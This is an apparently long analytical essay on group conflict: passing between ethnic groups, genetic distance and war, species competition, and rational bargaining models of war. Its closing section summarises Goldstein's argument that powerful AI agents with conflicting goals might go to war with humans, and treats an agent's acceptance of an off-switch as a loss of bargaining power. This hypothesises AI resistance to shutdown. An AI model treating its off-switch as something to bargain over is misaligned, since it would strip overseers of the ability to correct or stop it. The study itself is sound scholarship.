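Caselli and Coleman's other cases are weaker. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Hutu killers picked out Tutsi by height and nose shape, and killed some Hutu they mistook for Tutsi. Caselli and Coleman take these errors as evidence that the killers were policing a boundary rather than acting out of hatred, but killers driven by hatred could make the same errors. The killers also checked identity cards, on which the Belgian colonial government had begun recording ethnicity in the 1930s. The cards would have mattered much less if appearance had reliably distinguished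 Tutsi from Hutu.

Caselli and Coleman use India to argue that a short distance between groups keeps the peace. They say the Hindu majority refrains from exploiting Muslims because too many Muslims would pass as Hindus. To support their description of India as fairly harmonious, they cite 7,173 deaths in communal riots between 1950 and 1995, which is low for so large a population. That count leaves out the partition of 1947, when Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs killed hundreds of thousands of people despite the same supposedly short distance. Norway is their example of a country too homogeneous to fight over its oil, but it was also a settled democracy before it found any.

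Caselli and Coleman admit that systematic evidence is thin, because nobody has measured ethnic distance across many countries. The closest evidence is an experiment in Uganda, in which Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) showed people pictures of strangers and asked them to identify each stranger's ethnic group. Members of the largest group, the Baganda, recognised other Baganda about 70 per cent of the time and mistook about 20 per cent of outsiders for Baganda. Some people could also fool members of other groups about their own ethnicity when they had a reason to. So people can pass as members of another group in at least one country, and more easily between some groups than others.

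Desmet and colleagues found that divisions between groups whose languages split long ago predict civil conflict, while divisions from more recent splits do not. The model implies this if older splits make a language harder to learn. Another possible explanation is that speakers of very different languages want different things from the state, and some researchers have found that closely related peoples fight more. As for wealth, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) found that the risk of civil war rises and then falls as a country depends more on raw materials, but Fearon later showed that the result was not robust.

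### Conversion, colour and descent

Religion is a useful test because most religions accept converts and some seek them. After the Arab conquest of Egypt, the rulers imposed a poll tax on non-Muslims. According to Broadstreet's *Identity Taxation*, Egyptians escaped it by declaring their conversion to Islam before the authorities, taking an Arabic name and becoming the client of an Arab patron. Saleh finds in *On the Road to Heaven* that the tax led poorer Copts (Egyptian Christians) to convert, leaving a smaller and better-off Coptic minority.

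Mass conversion threatened revenue from the tax, as Encyclopaedia Iranica observes of the same tax in Persia, and around the year 700 some governors kept taxing converts. This is the dilution that Caselli and Coleman's model describes. But rulers did not always want to keep people out. *Taxing Identity* (Saleh and Tirole, 2021) compared a theory in which Egypt's rulers wanted only revenue with one in which they also wanted people to give up their old identity, and the evidence favoured the second. A ruler who wants converts may welcome the infiltrators whom group A fears in the model.

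Anyone could leave the taxed group, but the poll tax still lasted twelve centuries, from 641 to 1856, because many Copts did not want to leave. The model treats attachment to a religion as a barrier to passing into the other group, like the high price of a forged document. But the losing side places this barrier on itself, and it can change without any change in people's bodies or ancestry.

When the winners do want to keep people out, they can replace a boundary that some people cross with one that no outsider can. English colonists in Virginia at first called themselves Christians and their African slaves heathens, which raised the question of whether a baptised slave became free. In 1667 the colonial assembly decided that baptism did not free a slave. According to the text in Encyclopedia Virginia's *An act declaring that baptisme of slaves doth not exempt them* (2020), the reason was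 that masters who no longer feared losing their slaves would be readier to let them become Christians.

An act of 1662, printed in *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws*, had already made a child slave or free according to its mother's status, so having an English father did not free an enslaved woman's child. The code of 1705, in the American Social History Project's *Colonial Virginia Laws on Slavery and Servitude (1639-1705)*, repeated both rules. It also set a fine of 10,000 pounds of tobacco for any minister who married a white person to a Black or mixed-race person. By then the colonists usually spoke of whites and blacks. The difference in colour had existed from the start, but they began to rely on it to keep the groups apart when religion no longer did so.

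Toledo made a similar change in 1449 without a difference in colour to rely on. Many of the city's Jews had become Christians, mostly by force, and their descendants held public office. After a riot over a tax that one of these *conversos* was to collect, the city's leader, Pedro Sarmiento, issued the *Sentencia-Estatuto de Toledo*. In it he accused the *conversos* of practising Judaism in secret and of ruining the older Christian families, and he declared everyone of Jewish descent unfit for office and barred them from it, whatever their situation.

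The rule did not work for long. According to Martz (1994), in *Pure Blood Statutes in Sixteenth Century Toledo*, conversos held city office again by 1458, then lost their posts again ten years later. One merchant, Juan de Herrera y Santo Domingo, was the grandson of a man the Inquisition had punished for lighting candles on Friday nights and eating unleavened bread. In 1557 he bought a seat on the council, then dropped the half of his surname that people connected with the punishment. Few of his neighbours were fooled, but the crown needed money for its wars. Conversos still got onto the council after the crown imposed a new statute on it in the 1560s.

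People crossed even the American colour bar, and more often than it appeared. Under the "one-drop rule", anyone with an African ancestor counted as Black, including many people who looked white. In *Choosing Racial Identity in the United States, 1880-1940*, Dahis, Nix and Qian (2019) matched individual men's records from one census to the next and looked for changes in their recorded race. They estimate that more than 300,000 Black men passed for white in those sixty years. Even if none of the men they could not match had passed, at least 1.4 per cent of all Black men would have done so between one census and the next.

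Some of these changes could be false matches or mistakes by census-takers, who decided what race to write down. Dahis and colleagues think such errors are unlikely to explain the result, because they should also have produced changes from white to Black, and those were negligible. The men who passed earned more afterwards and often moved away. Their relatives had to pass with them or be left behind. About 30 per cent of the men were recorded as Black again in the following census. Segregation continued despite this passing, just as the seizure in the example is still worthwhile after 15 Bs have joined.

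### What the argument needs

The game ends after one round, so it explains why exclusion benefits the As at a particular time, but not directly why exclusion persists. A natural extension is that the As will exclude the Bs again in every generation in which the condition holds. Passing can end the conflict if everyone in the losing group joins the winning one, as nearly happened in Egypt. A boundary that nobody can cross prevents this, but the conflict can still end in other ways. Apartheid ended when maintaining it had become too great a burden, even though black South Africans were no more able to pass for white in 1994 than in 1950.

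Conflict also requires something to seize. Caselli and Coleman expect ethnic conflict to fade as economies come to depend on skills instead of land and minerals, because nobody can take another person's skills. But slaveholders took both skilled and unskilled labour by owning people. If humans bred a second intelligent species to work for them, its labour would be the main thing worth seizing, and economic growth might make that labour more valuable.

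The As must also be able to act as a group. In the basic model they are identical and share equally, but Caselli and Coleman report that the results still hold if leaders take more. A harder problem is that individual As can profit by letting Bs in. The Spanish crown sold offices to conversos, and some slaveholders in the American South tacitly allowed slaves who looked white to walk away. An uncrossable boundary prevents this, because nobody can sell membership of a species, but a human fishing crew could still ally with dolphins against other crews and share the catch.

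### Species that can never pass

For a second species, φ would be infinite and the last column of the table would apply. No prize would be too large to seize, although the cost of seizure and the size of the stronger group would still limit seizure. But once nobody passes, making passing harder has no effect. With 100 units to share, a passing cost of 1.5 protects the As as well as an infinite one. A member of the second species would be no more excluded than a human whom everyone recognises as an outsider, so for most prizes a species boundary would add little to the worst boundaries that humans already have.

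Caselli and Coleman's 2006 version includes one human boundary that almost nobody could cross, between men and women. They argue that it fits the model because men nearly everywhere treated women's bodies and earnings as the property of fathers and husbands. But they also see a limit, since a man loses income himself if his talented wife cannot take a well-paid job. Joint businesses between humans and dolphins might have some of the same effect.

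Individuals between the two groups could make passing possible again if there were enough of them. Caselli and Coleman ask why no country has a ruling class of tall people, since height is visible and hard to change. They answer that most people are close to average height, so any cutoff that made exclusion worthwhile would have many people near it whom officials could not sort reliably. Enhanced humans would be similarly hard to separate if they formed a continuum with everyone else, as Bostrom expects. The boundary would be much easier to police if there were two distinct clusters with few people between them.

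Mixed ancestry does not always erase the boundary between groups. The anthropologist Alice Brues, quoted by Caselli and Coleman, describes how Americans of mixed descent joined whichever race they resembled. Genes moved in both directions, but the visible difference remained because society kept sorting people by appearance. Apartheid officials could even classify a child as Coloured, their category for people of mixed race, while both parents remained legally white.

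Rules for classifying people of mixed ancestry can also loosen. Ventura and Flores (2025), in *Rise of Multiracials*, think that the American habit of assigning them to a single race is waning. The census has let people report more than one race since 2000. In Brazil, which never had a one-drop rule, Freeman, Telles and Goldberg (2025), in *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil*, attribute most of a large recent change in the country's racial make-up to people changing how they identify. Even with this blurred boundary, White Brazilians are still much richer on average than Black Brazilians.

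Caselli and Coleman recommend tax breaks for interracial couples to blur the boundary between races. A similar policy could work for posthumans who can still have children with ordinary humans. The only intermediates between humans and uplifted dolphins would be partly uplifted dolphins, which would be closer to humans in intelligence than wild dolphins are but would look just like them.

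## Do groups that are more alike fight less?

In the game where losers try to pass into the winning group, everyone values the resource equally. Real groups may want different things, which would leave them less to fight over. A difference in kind could therefore make conflict less likely by giving each side different needs, even though it makes the boundary between them harder to cross.

In *War and Relatedness*, the economists Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013) examined nearly two centuries of disputes between states and found that closely related populations fought each other more. They were testing the view of the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who in 1906 linked dissimilarity between groups with "war and plunder" and thought that related societies would fight each other less.

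### Wars between related peoples

Spolaore and Wacziarg took their records from the Correlates of War project, which grades relations between two states each year on a scale from 0 (no militarized conflict) to 5 (a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths). They counted any grade of 3 or above as a conflict. Of the 13,175 pairs of countries they studied, 744 had at least one conflict between 1816 and 2001, and 275 fought a war.

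Spolaore and Wacziarg measured relatedness by *genetic distance*, using a statistic called FST that compares how common different versions of the same genes are in two populations. They chose genes that natural selection does not affect. These genes change by chance at a fairly steady rate, so the distance mostly reflects how long ago the two populations separated. Among the 42 populations in the data, the closest are the Danes and the English, at 0.0021, and the furthest apart are the Mbuti of central Africa and the people of Papua New Guinea, at 0.4573. For countries with several peoples, they took an average weighted by the size of each group.

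Almost 54 per cent of the wars were between countries in the quarter of pairs closest in ancestry, and only ten were in the most distant quarter. Seven of those ten involved South Africa, which counts as distant from Europe because most of its people are African, though its rulers in these wars were of European descent.

Geography explains much of this pattern, because neighbouring peoples tend to be related and can attack each other more easily. The table shows the estimated fall in the chance of conflict when genetic distance rises by one standard deviation (0.068 in the worldwide data).

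| Comparison | Fall in the chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| No controls | 69% |
| Controls for geography and colonial ties | 24% |
| Same controls, using the populations of 1500 to correct for later migration | 37% |
| Same controls, European pairs only | 38% |
| Year by year, 1816–2001, also controlling for alliances and democracy | 9% |
| Year by year, 1953–2000, with further controls | 7% |

A fall of 24 per cent means that about 4.3 pairs in every hundred would have had a conflict instead of 5.6. The effect also held among pairs with no European member and in the years after the Cold War. Countries with more distant religions also had fewer conflicts, which counts against the idea that different civilisations tend to clash. The year-by-year estimates are much smaller, possibly because conflict is rare in any single year.

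These results concern whether conflict starts. Among pairs that did come into conflict, genetic distance did not predict how intense the fighting became or how many people it killed. The main estimates also don't measure persistence, because they count a pair that fought once the same as a pair that fought in every generation. Spolaore and Wacziarg found some evidence that the effect reverses for countries that share a border, so that genetically distant neighbours fight more. They warn against making much of this, since few pairs share a border, but it is relevant here because a second intelligent species would probably be a neighbour.

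Another weakness is that the data cover only conflicts between recognised states. They leave out most colonial conquests, such as Britain's war against the Zulu kingdom in 1879, because the Correlates of War project separately lists wars against peoples without a recognised state. European empires fought many such wars against peoples very distant from their own, so omitting them probably makes distant peoples look more peaceful towards each other than they were.

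### Why similar peoples might fight

Spolaore and Wacziarg explain the finding with two people in a room with a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. If they have the same tastes, they will want the same sandwich and may fight over it. If the room also has a television, people with the same tastes will agree on what to watch, and people with different tastes may fight over the remote control. The sandwich is a *rival good*, which one person can have only if the other does not. The television programme is a *public good*, which everyone gets whether they like it or not. States have mostly fought over land, cities and resources, which are rival goods.

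In their model, a population inherits its ancestors' taste with some probability, say 0.8, and otherwise switches to the alternative. Two populations then share a taste with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if they split one step ago, and about 0.56 if they split two steps ago. War breaks out only if both sides prefer the kind of prize in dispute, which halves these numbers, so the chance of war is 0.34 for the closer pair and 0.28 for the more distant one. A possible example is that peoples who kept cattle and had inherited the ability to digest milk as adults would have cared more about pasture, and fought over it more, than peoples who had not.

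In the published version, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016) add that rulers have more reason to conquer people similar to their own, because those people will disagree with them less about government and policy afterwards. They find support for both explanations in conflicts over natural resources and in changes of territory, including decolonization. If they are right, an empire should be most willing to give up the colonies whose people differ most from its own.

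A simpler possibility is that related populations interact more and so develop more disputes, as Spolaore and Wacziarg argued in an early draft in 2009. A discussion of that draft on the blog Overcoming Bias included the objection that genetic distance may track contact between nations better than distance on a map does. Greece is close to Libya, for example, but the Mediterranean separates them. The later controls for seas, borders and trade weaken this objection but don't remove it, because peoples can have dealings that these controls miss. The correlation between relatedness and conflict appears in every version of the paper, while the explanation has changed, so the correlation deserves more confidence than any of the explanations.

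### Competition without fighting

Ecologists have an older version of the argument. A species' *niche* is the range of food, places and conditions that it lives on, and two species compete more strongly the more their niches overlap. The standard model is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it separately in the 1920s and early 1930s. It describes how the numbers of two species, N₁ and N₂, change over time:

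- dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂)/K₁
- dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁)/K₂

Here r is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room, and K is its *carrying capacity*, the number of members its surroundings can support when it lives alone. The *competition coefficient* a₁₂ is how much one more member of species 2 slows species 1's growth, compared with one more member of species 1. It is 0 if the two species need nothing in common. It is 0.5 if two members of species 2 use as much of what species 1 needs as one member of species 1 does.

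Suppose the carrying capacities are 100 and 80, and both coefficients are 0.5. The populations stop changing when N₁ = 100 − 0.5N₂ and N₂ = 80 − 0.5N₁, which gives N₁ = 80 and N₂ = 40. If both coefficients are 0.9 instead, species 1 at its capacity of 100 uses as much of what species 2 needs as 90 members of species 2 would. The surroundings can support only 80 members of species 2, so species 2 dies out, however numerous it was at the start.

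| Both competition coefficients | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 |

In general, two species coexist when each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. In this example, each extra member of species 1 lowers species 1's growth rate by 1/100 of its maximum and species 2's by a₂₁/80 of its maximum. The effect on species 2 is smaller only if the overlap, a₂₁, is below 0.8, so species 2 cannot survive a greater overlap.

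One species can displace another without violence. The equations have no term for fighting, and the losing species may simply raise fewer young. The Russian biologist G. F. Gause showed this in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. When he kept two species in the same tubes, one ate and multiplied until the other disappeared. When he paired the losing species with a third, which fed in a different part of the tube, both survived. Some researchers think the Neanderthals disappeared in a similar way.

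In the model, then, the danger comes from having similar needs. Humans and uplifted dolphins would compete for herring but hardly for farmland, so their coefficients would be well below those of two human populations living in the same valley. A posthuman species that ate the same food and lived in the same cities as ordinary humans would have needs that overlapped almost completely with theirs. If its members were better at earning a living and raising children, it could displace ordinary humans without either side hating the other.

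But the model leaves out some things that matter for intelligent species. It treats carrying capacity as fixed, whereas people have raised theirs many times by farming and industry. It also omits trade, which can make each side better off for having the other nearby. Such a benefit would make the competition coefficients negative.

### Divisions within countries

Studies of civil conflict seem to contradict the idea that difference reduces fighting. In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) studied 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, in five-year periods. They recorded a conflict in a period if fighting between the government and an internal opponent killed at least 25 people in one year. In a review published the same year, they reported that a third of all countries have had a civil conflict.

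Esteban and colleagues describe a country's ethnic make-up with several indices, two of which increase the risk of conflict:

- *Fractionalization* is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. If nᵢ is group i's share of the population, it equals the sum of nᵢ(1 − nᵢ) over all groups.
- *Polarization* is high when a country has a few large groups that are far apart. It equals the sum of nᵢ²nⱼdᵢⱼ over all pairs of groups, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j.

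A country with two equal groups at a distance of 1 from each other has a fractionalization of 0.5 and a polarization of 0.25. If it had ten equal groups, all at a distance of 1 from each other, its fractionalization would rise to 0.9 but its polarization would fall to 0.09.

The distances are based on languages, not genes. Esteban and colleagues wanted to measure how far groups disagree about policy, but past fighting may have shaped people's opinions, so they used the family tree of languages as a substitute. By their formula, Spanish is about 0.04 from Catalan, with which it shares seven branches of the tree, and 1 from Basque, with which it shares none. The polarization index therefore gives most of its weight to very old divisions.

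When polarization rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile of countries, with everything else at its average, the chance of conflict in a five-year period rises from about 13 to 29 per cent. The same increase in fractionalization raises it from 12 to 25 per cent. Esteban and colleagues had predicted that polarization would matter more when the prize is public, like control of the government or the dominance of a religion. They expected fractionalization to matter more when the prize is private, like oil revenue, because a small winning group shares it among fewer people. They used oil reserves to indicate private prizes and autocracy to indicate public ones, and the results fitted the prediction.

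In their estimates, a conflict in the previous five years also multiplies the odds of conflict in the present period by about 15, a much larger effect than that of either ethnic index. Some of this may come from lasting features of a country that the controls miss, but recent fighting evidently predicts current fighting better than a country's ethnic makeup does.

In *Diversity and Conflict*, Arbatli, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) argue that differences between individuals matter more in causing conflict than divisions between groups. They measure diversity as the chance that two people from the same population carry different versions of a gene. In a sample of 53 indigenous peoples, diversity falls with distance from East Africa along the routes humans took as they spread across the world, because each band that moved on carried only part of the genetic variety of the population it left.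 The researchers used this pattern to predict the diversity of the ancestral populations of 150 countries, then adjusted for migration since 1500.

Arbatli and colleagues compared a country at the 10th percentile of diversity, such as South Korea, with one at the 90th, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. The more diverse country would have 2.3 more new civil conflicts between 1960 and 2017, a period in which the average country had 1.2. Its chance of conflict in a five-year period would be 34 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the less diverse country. Fighting between factions of the same group also becomes much more likely as diversity increases, and divisions between ethnic groups cannot easily explain this. The researchers think diversity leads to conflict partly by reducing trust and widening disagreement about policy.

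This finding and Spolaore and Wacziarg's could both be true, though they can look contradictory. As Collins explains in the blog post *Does genetic diversity increase conflict?*, people often confuse genetic diversity, the variety within a population, with genetic distance, the separation between populations. A people can be very diverse and still be closely related to its neighbours.

It is more disputable what the genes stand for. Both teams use stretches of DNA with no known effect on behaviour as a clue to other traits that people inherit from their parents, including customs. Arbatli and colleagues also rely mainly on diversity predicted from distance from East Africa, so anything else that changes with that distance could produce the same result. They controlled for terrain, climate, institutions and continent, and found similar results when they left out the Americas and Oceania. These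 checks rule out many alternatives, but a correlation is little evidence of how migrations tens of thousands of years ago could have contributed to a civil war in the 1990s.

### Weak states and peaceful neighbours

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2003) doubt that ethnic make-up matters much. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, they found that more diverse countries were no more likely to have significant civil violence once they controlled for income. They argue that civil wars start where conditions favour guerrillas, namely in poor countries with weak governments, political instability, rough terrain and large populations. A small band of rebels can survive there whether or not its cause is ethnic.

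Esteban and colleagues reply that earlier researchers used fractionalization because it was available, and that there was no reason to expect it to capture the divisions that lead to war. This explains why polarization could matter even if fractionalization did not, but it does not fully settle the disagreement, because Esteban and colleagues also found an effect of fractionalization. The two accounts are partly compatible, since ethnic divisions may give people reasons to fight and a weak state may give them the opportunity.

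Fearon and Laitin also found that civil wars were so numerous in the 1990s mainly because long conflicts had been accumulating since the 1950s and 1960s, not because the end of the Cold War set off a sudden wave of new ones. Wars were starting faster than they were ending, and governments too weak to prevent a rebellion often can't end it either.

These studies all focus on what distinguishes the countries that fight, which can make fighting seem more common than it is. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), Fearon and Laitin point out that peaceful and even cooperative relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence. They estimated that in Africa between 1960 and 1979, only about one in two thousand potential cases of ethnic violence between neighbouring groups led to actual violence. A theory that difference causes conflict also has to explain why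 neighbouring ethnic groups so rarely fight.

Their own explanation is that institutions stop quarrels between individuals from spreading to whole groups. For example, each group may punish its own members when they wrong an outsider. If a dolphin cut a fishing crew's nets, the crew would leave the punishment to the other dolphins, who know the culprit and want to keep the peace. This works even if the groups cannot tell each other's members apart, and they need nothing in common except an interest in avoiding a feud.

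### Different needs and different membership

*The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2017) reconciles the two sets of findings by distinguishing between rival and public goods. Two states can each have their own laws, language and religion, so their differences in taste do little harm, and they fight mainly over rival goods that both want. Groups within one state have to live with the same laws, so the further apart their tastes are, the more it matters who chooses them. This fits the finding that polarization is most dangerous when the prize is a public good.

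Distance between groups does not explain the effect of fractionalization, because the formula for fractionalization does not include it. When the prize is oil money, everyone wants the same thing, and groups matter only because they determine who gets a share. Group membership can therefore divide people who are alike in every other respect, as it did the Rattlers and the Eagles. Groups with different needs should fight less over rival goods, but belonging to different groups still gives people a way to organise a fight over them.

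The distinction is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. The best test would compare pairs of groups that share a state with pairs that do not, where the distance between the groups in each pair is known. As of 2013, Spolaore and Wacziarg knew of no study that had measured genetic distance between the groups in a civil conflict, perhaps because the data were not detailed enough.

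If the distinction is right, the different needs of humans and dolphins would make conflict less likely under separate governments but more likely under a common one. With separate governments, they would quarrel about herring and little else. Under a common government, they would also have to agree on how much noise ships may make, what may go into the sea, and whether drowning a dolphin in a net is an accident or a crime.

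Genetic distances between human populations are tiny beside the gap between species. FST, which is 0.4573 between the Mbuti and Papua New Guineans, compares only how common certain variants are in each population, and nearly all human DNA is the same everywhere. Any two people differ at roughly one in every thousand letters of their DNA, while a human and a chimpanzee differ at about twelve in every thousand. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins lived some 90 million years ago, and genetic distance doesn't apply to an artificial agent. Extending the trend in Spolaore and Wacziarg's data to chimpanzees, dolphins or artificial agents would be guesswork, because even the most distant human peoples can eat each other's food, farm each other's land and live in each other's cities.

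## Why do rivals fight when both would gain from peace, and does difference make it worse?

Two groups that want the same thing can divide it instead of fighting. If human crews and uplifted dolphins go to war over the herring in a bay, they will lose boats and lives and probably scatter the fish. Both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division the war would have produced, and keep what it would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, writes that the central puzzle about war is why it recurs despite its costs. He argues that the usual explanations, such as the lack of a world government, do not solve this puzzle by themselves.

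### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are rivals over a prize worth 1, and A would win a war with probability p. War would destroy a fraction d of the prize, and the winner would take the rest. This setup comes from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In Fearon's version, each side instead loses a fixed amount by fighting.

- A can expect p(1 − d) from a war, so A accepts any share of at least that much.
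- B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so B accepts any division that leaves A with at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The *bargaining range* is the set of divisions between these two limits, all of which both sides prefer to fighting. If the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, p is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Each side can then expect 0.4 from a war, so both do better with any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A's chance of winning is 0.9 instead, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92. B gets much less, but both sides still prefer a deal in that range to war. The width of the range always equals d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

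A and B don't need to like each other for this to hold. Hatred would eliminate the range of deals both prefer to fighting only if a side enjoyed fighting enough to make up for the losses.

The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that they don't enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks few disputes are indivisible, because rivals can usually add money or other concessions. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. The sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. They don't because the loser might refuse to accept the result.

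### Disagreeing about who would win

In practice each side acts on its own estimate of p. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at pA, and B puts A's chance at pB. A demands at least pA(1 − d), while B will concede at most 1 − (1 − pB)(1 − d). No division satisfies both if pA − pB is greater than d/(1 − d). When d is 0.2, this happens if A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 25 percentage points.

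Smaller disagreements don't prevent a deal. If A puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent and B puts A's chance at 40, each side demands 0.48, which leaves 0.04 to spare. If A puts its chance at 70 per cent and B still puts it at 40, A demands 0.56 and B demands 0.48. Those demands add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to divide, so there is no deal.

The two sides could avoid this by comparing what they know, since, as Fearon points out, two fully rational sides with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. But each side has reasons to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to keep an advantage in battle. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" meant 95 per cent, the estimates were 45 percentage points apart,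 and a deal could have existed only if war would destroy nearly a third of what was at stake. The Japanese had better spies and knew how much their army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they would have suspected a bluff, and explaining Japan's plans would have made those plans less likely to work. Japan attacked that February and won the war.

What the rivals are unsure about also matters. In the survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) show that if rivals know each other's strength and are unsure only how much the other minds the losses from fighting, a mediator can keep the peace by proposing shares in proportion to strength. If they are unsure of each other's strength, and the losses from war are small enough compared with that uncertainty, no way of bargaining can guarantee peace.

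For example, suppose the dolphins are either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of beating humans, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. The dolphins know which they are, but humans know only that there is a one in four chance that they are strong. If the disputed prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, strong dolphins would rather fight than accept less than 0.7. If claiming to be strong were enough to get 0.7, weak dolphins would claim it too, and humans would rather fight than give that much to dolphins who are probably weak. Humans can therefore believe a claim of strength only if it carries a risk of war that weak dolphins would not take. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the chance of war in this example is at least 16 per cent, however good the diplomats are.

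Baliga and Sjöström also argue that war can be harder to avoid between unequal rivals than between evenly matched ones. Rivals who agree that they are equal can split the prize equally, but those who agree on which side is stronger and disagree about how much stronger it is may be unable to avoid a war.

### Fearing a future peace

Two sides can agree exactly on who would win and still fight because of a *commitment problem*, in which both prefer a deal to war but cannot trust each other to keep it. This often happens when there is a *power shift*, a change over time in each side's chance of winning.

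Suppose humans and dolphins have a catch worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner gets both catches, but the war destroys a fifth of each. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning now and a 30 per cent chance next year, when the dolphins will have better weapons. Next year the dolphins will also be the side that proposes how to divide the catch.

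- If humans fight now, they can expect 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28.
- If they keep the peace, the most the dolphins can give them this year is the whole catch, worth 1. Next year humans could expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from a war, so the dolphins will offer them 0.24. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1.24.

Humans attack, even though the dolphins would have given up this year's entire catch to prevent it. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 0.7 of each year's catch. Over the two years, it would be worth 1.4 to the humans and 0.6 to the dolphins, who can expect only 0.32 from war. But nothing would stop the dolphins from cutting the humans' share to 0.24 next year. If the power shift were smaller, so that the humans' chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, the best peace would be worth 1.32 to them and they would have no reason to attack.

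Fearon emphasises that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans against Germany's ally Austria-Hungary without invading anyone, and a Russian promise not to do so would have been worthless. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

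The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. In Powell's model, rivals who bargain indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present are sure to fight if one side's chance of winning will fall by more than d/(1 − d) between one deal and the next. When d is 0.2, that threshold is 25 percentage points, so a sudden fall of 50 points would cause a war. The same fall spread over ten deals need not, because the rising side could compensate the declining side for each small loss as it happened.

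An advantage in striking first has a similar effect. If each side has a 65 per cent chance of winning by attacking first and a 35 per cent chance if it waits, each could expect 0.52 of what is at stake from a surprise attack, and no division could give both sides that much.

Sometimes the concession that would keep the peace would also shift power to the rival. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem *Ethelred's trap*, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone.

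Commitment problems explain why wars persist better than disagreements about strength do. Powell cites a later study by Fearon, who observed that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and tactics. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. One likely reason civil wars last longer is that states can keep their armies after making peace, while rebels usually have to give up their weapons and then depend on the government's good faith. The comparison is rough, but if differences between the two sides were the main thing that prolonged wars, one would expect civil wars to be shorter, because people within a country usually have more in common than people in different countries.

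### Goldstein's three causes of war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this model to artificial agents whose goals conflict with those of humans, and that can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong between such agents and humans: information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

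*Information failures* are disagreements about who would win a war. Humans and artificial agents would have no earlier wars with each other from which to judge their chances. A system's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to whether it would win a war. Weapons such as germs and poison gas might not affect machines. People also cannot easily tell from a trained system's inner workings how it will pursue a goal.

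These facts make the outcome hard to predict, but both sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds that humans and artificial agents might analyse the same data in different ways. He also expects many humans to be overconfident because they think of machines as docile tools. If humans are certain they will win and the machines put the humans' chance below 75 per cent, no deal is acceptable to both sides when d is 0.2.

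By Fearon's strict standard, rational sides with the same data should not disagree, so Goldstein's argument must be about imperfect reasoners. Fearon suspects that poor reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis became less confident of winning because the other side refused to back down. This makes Goldstein's argument more plausible, but it also means human leaders badly misjudge each other even though they have the same kind of mind.

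Goldstein expects *power shifts* for three reasons. AI systems have become predictably more accurate as developers used more data and computing power. Some of their abilities have appeared suddenly. They can also help build better AI systems, which could make progress accelerate. Some disputes would be about power itself, such as whether humans may switch an agent off. An agent that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, much as Finland would have been without its islands.

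*Missing focal points* affect how a war escalates. A focal point is a conspicuous line or rule that each side expects the other to respect. Goldstein takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that countries at war often limit the fighting without a formal agreement. China and the United States, for example, fought each other in Korea but not in China or America. A coast or river makes a good limit because it is an obvious place to stop, while a line across an open plain could just as easily be a mile further on. A ban on gas works for the same reason, because it is clearer than a limit on how much gas each side may use.

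Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a *stag hunt*, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The table shows what one side gets.

| One side's choice | If the other side wages total war | If the other side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

Let q be the probability that the other side limits the war. Restraint is then worth 0.4q on average, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if q is greater than 0.5. A focal point helps by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

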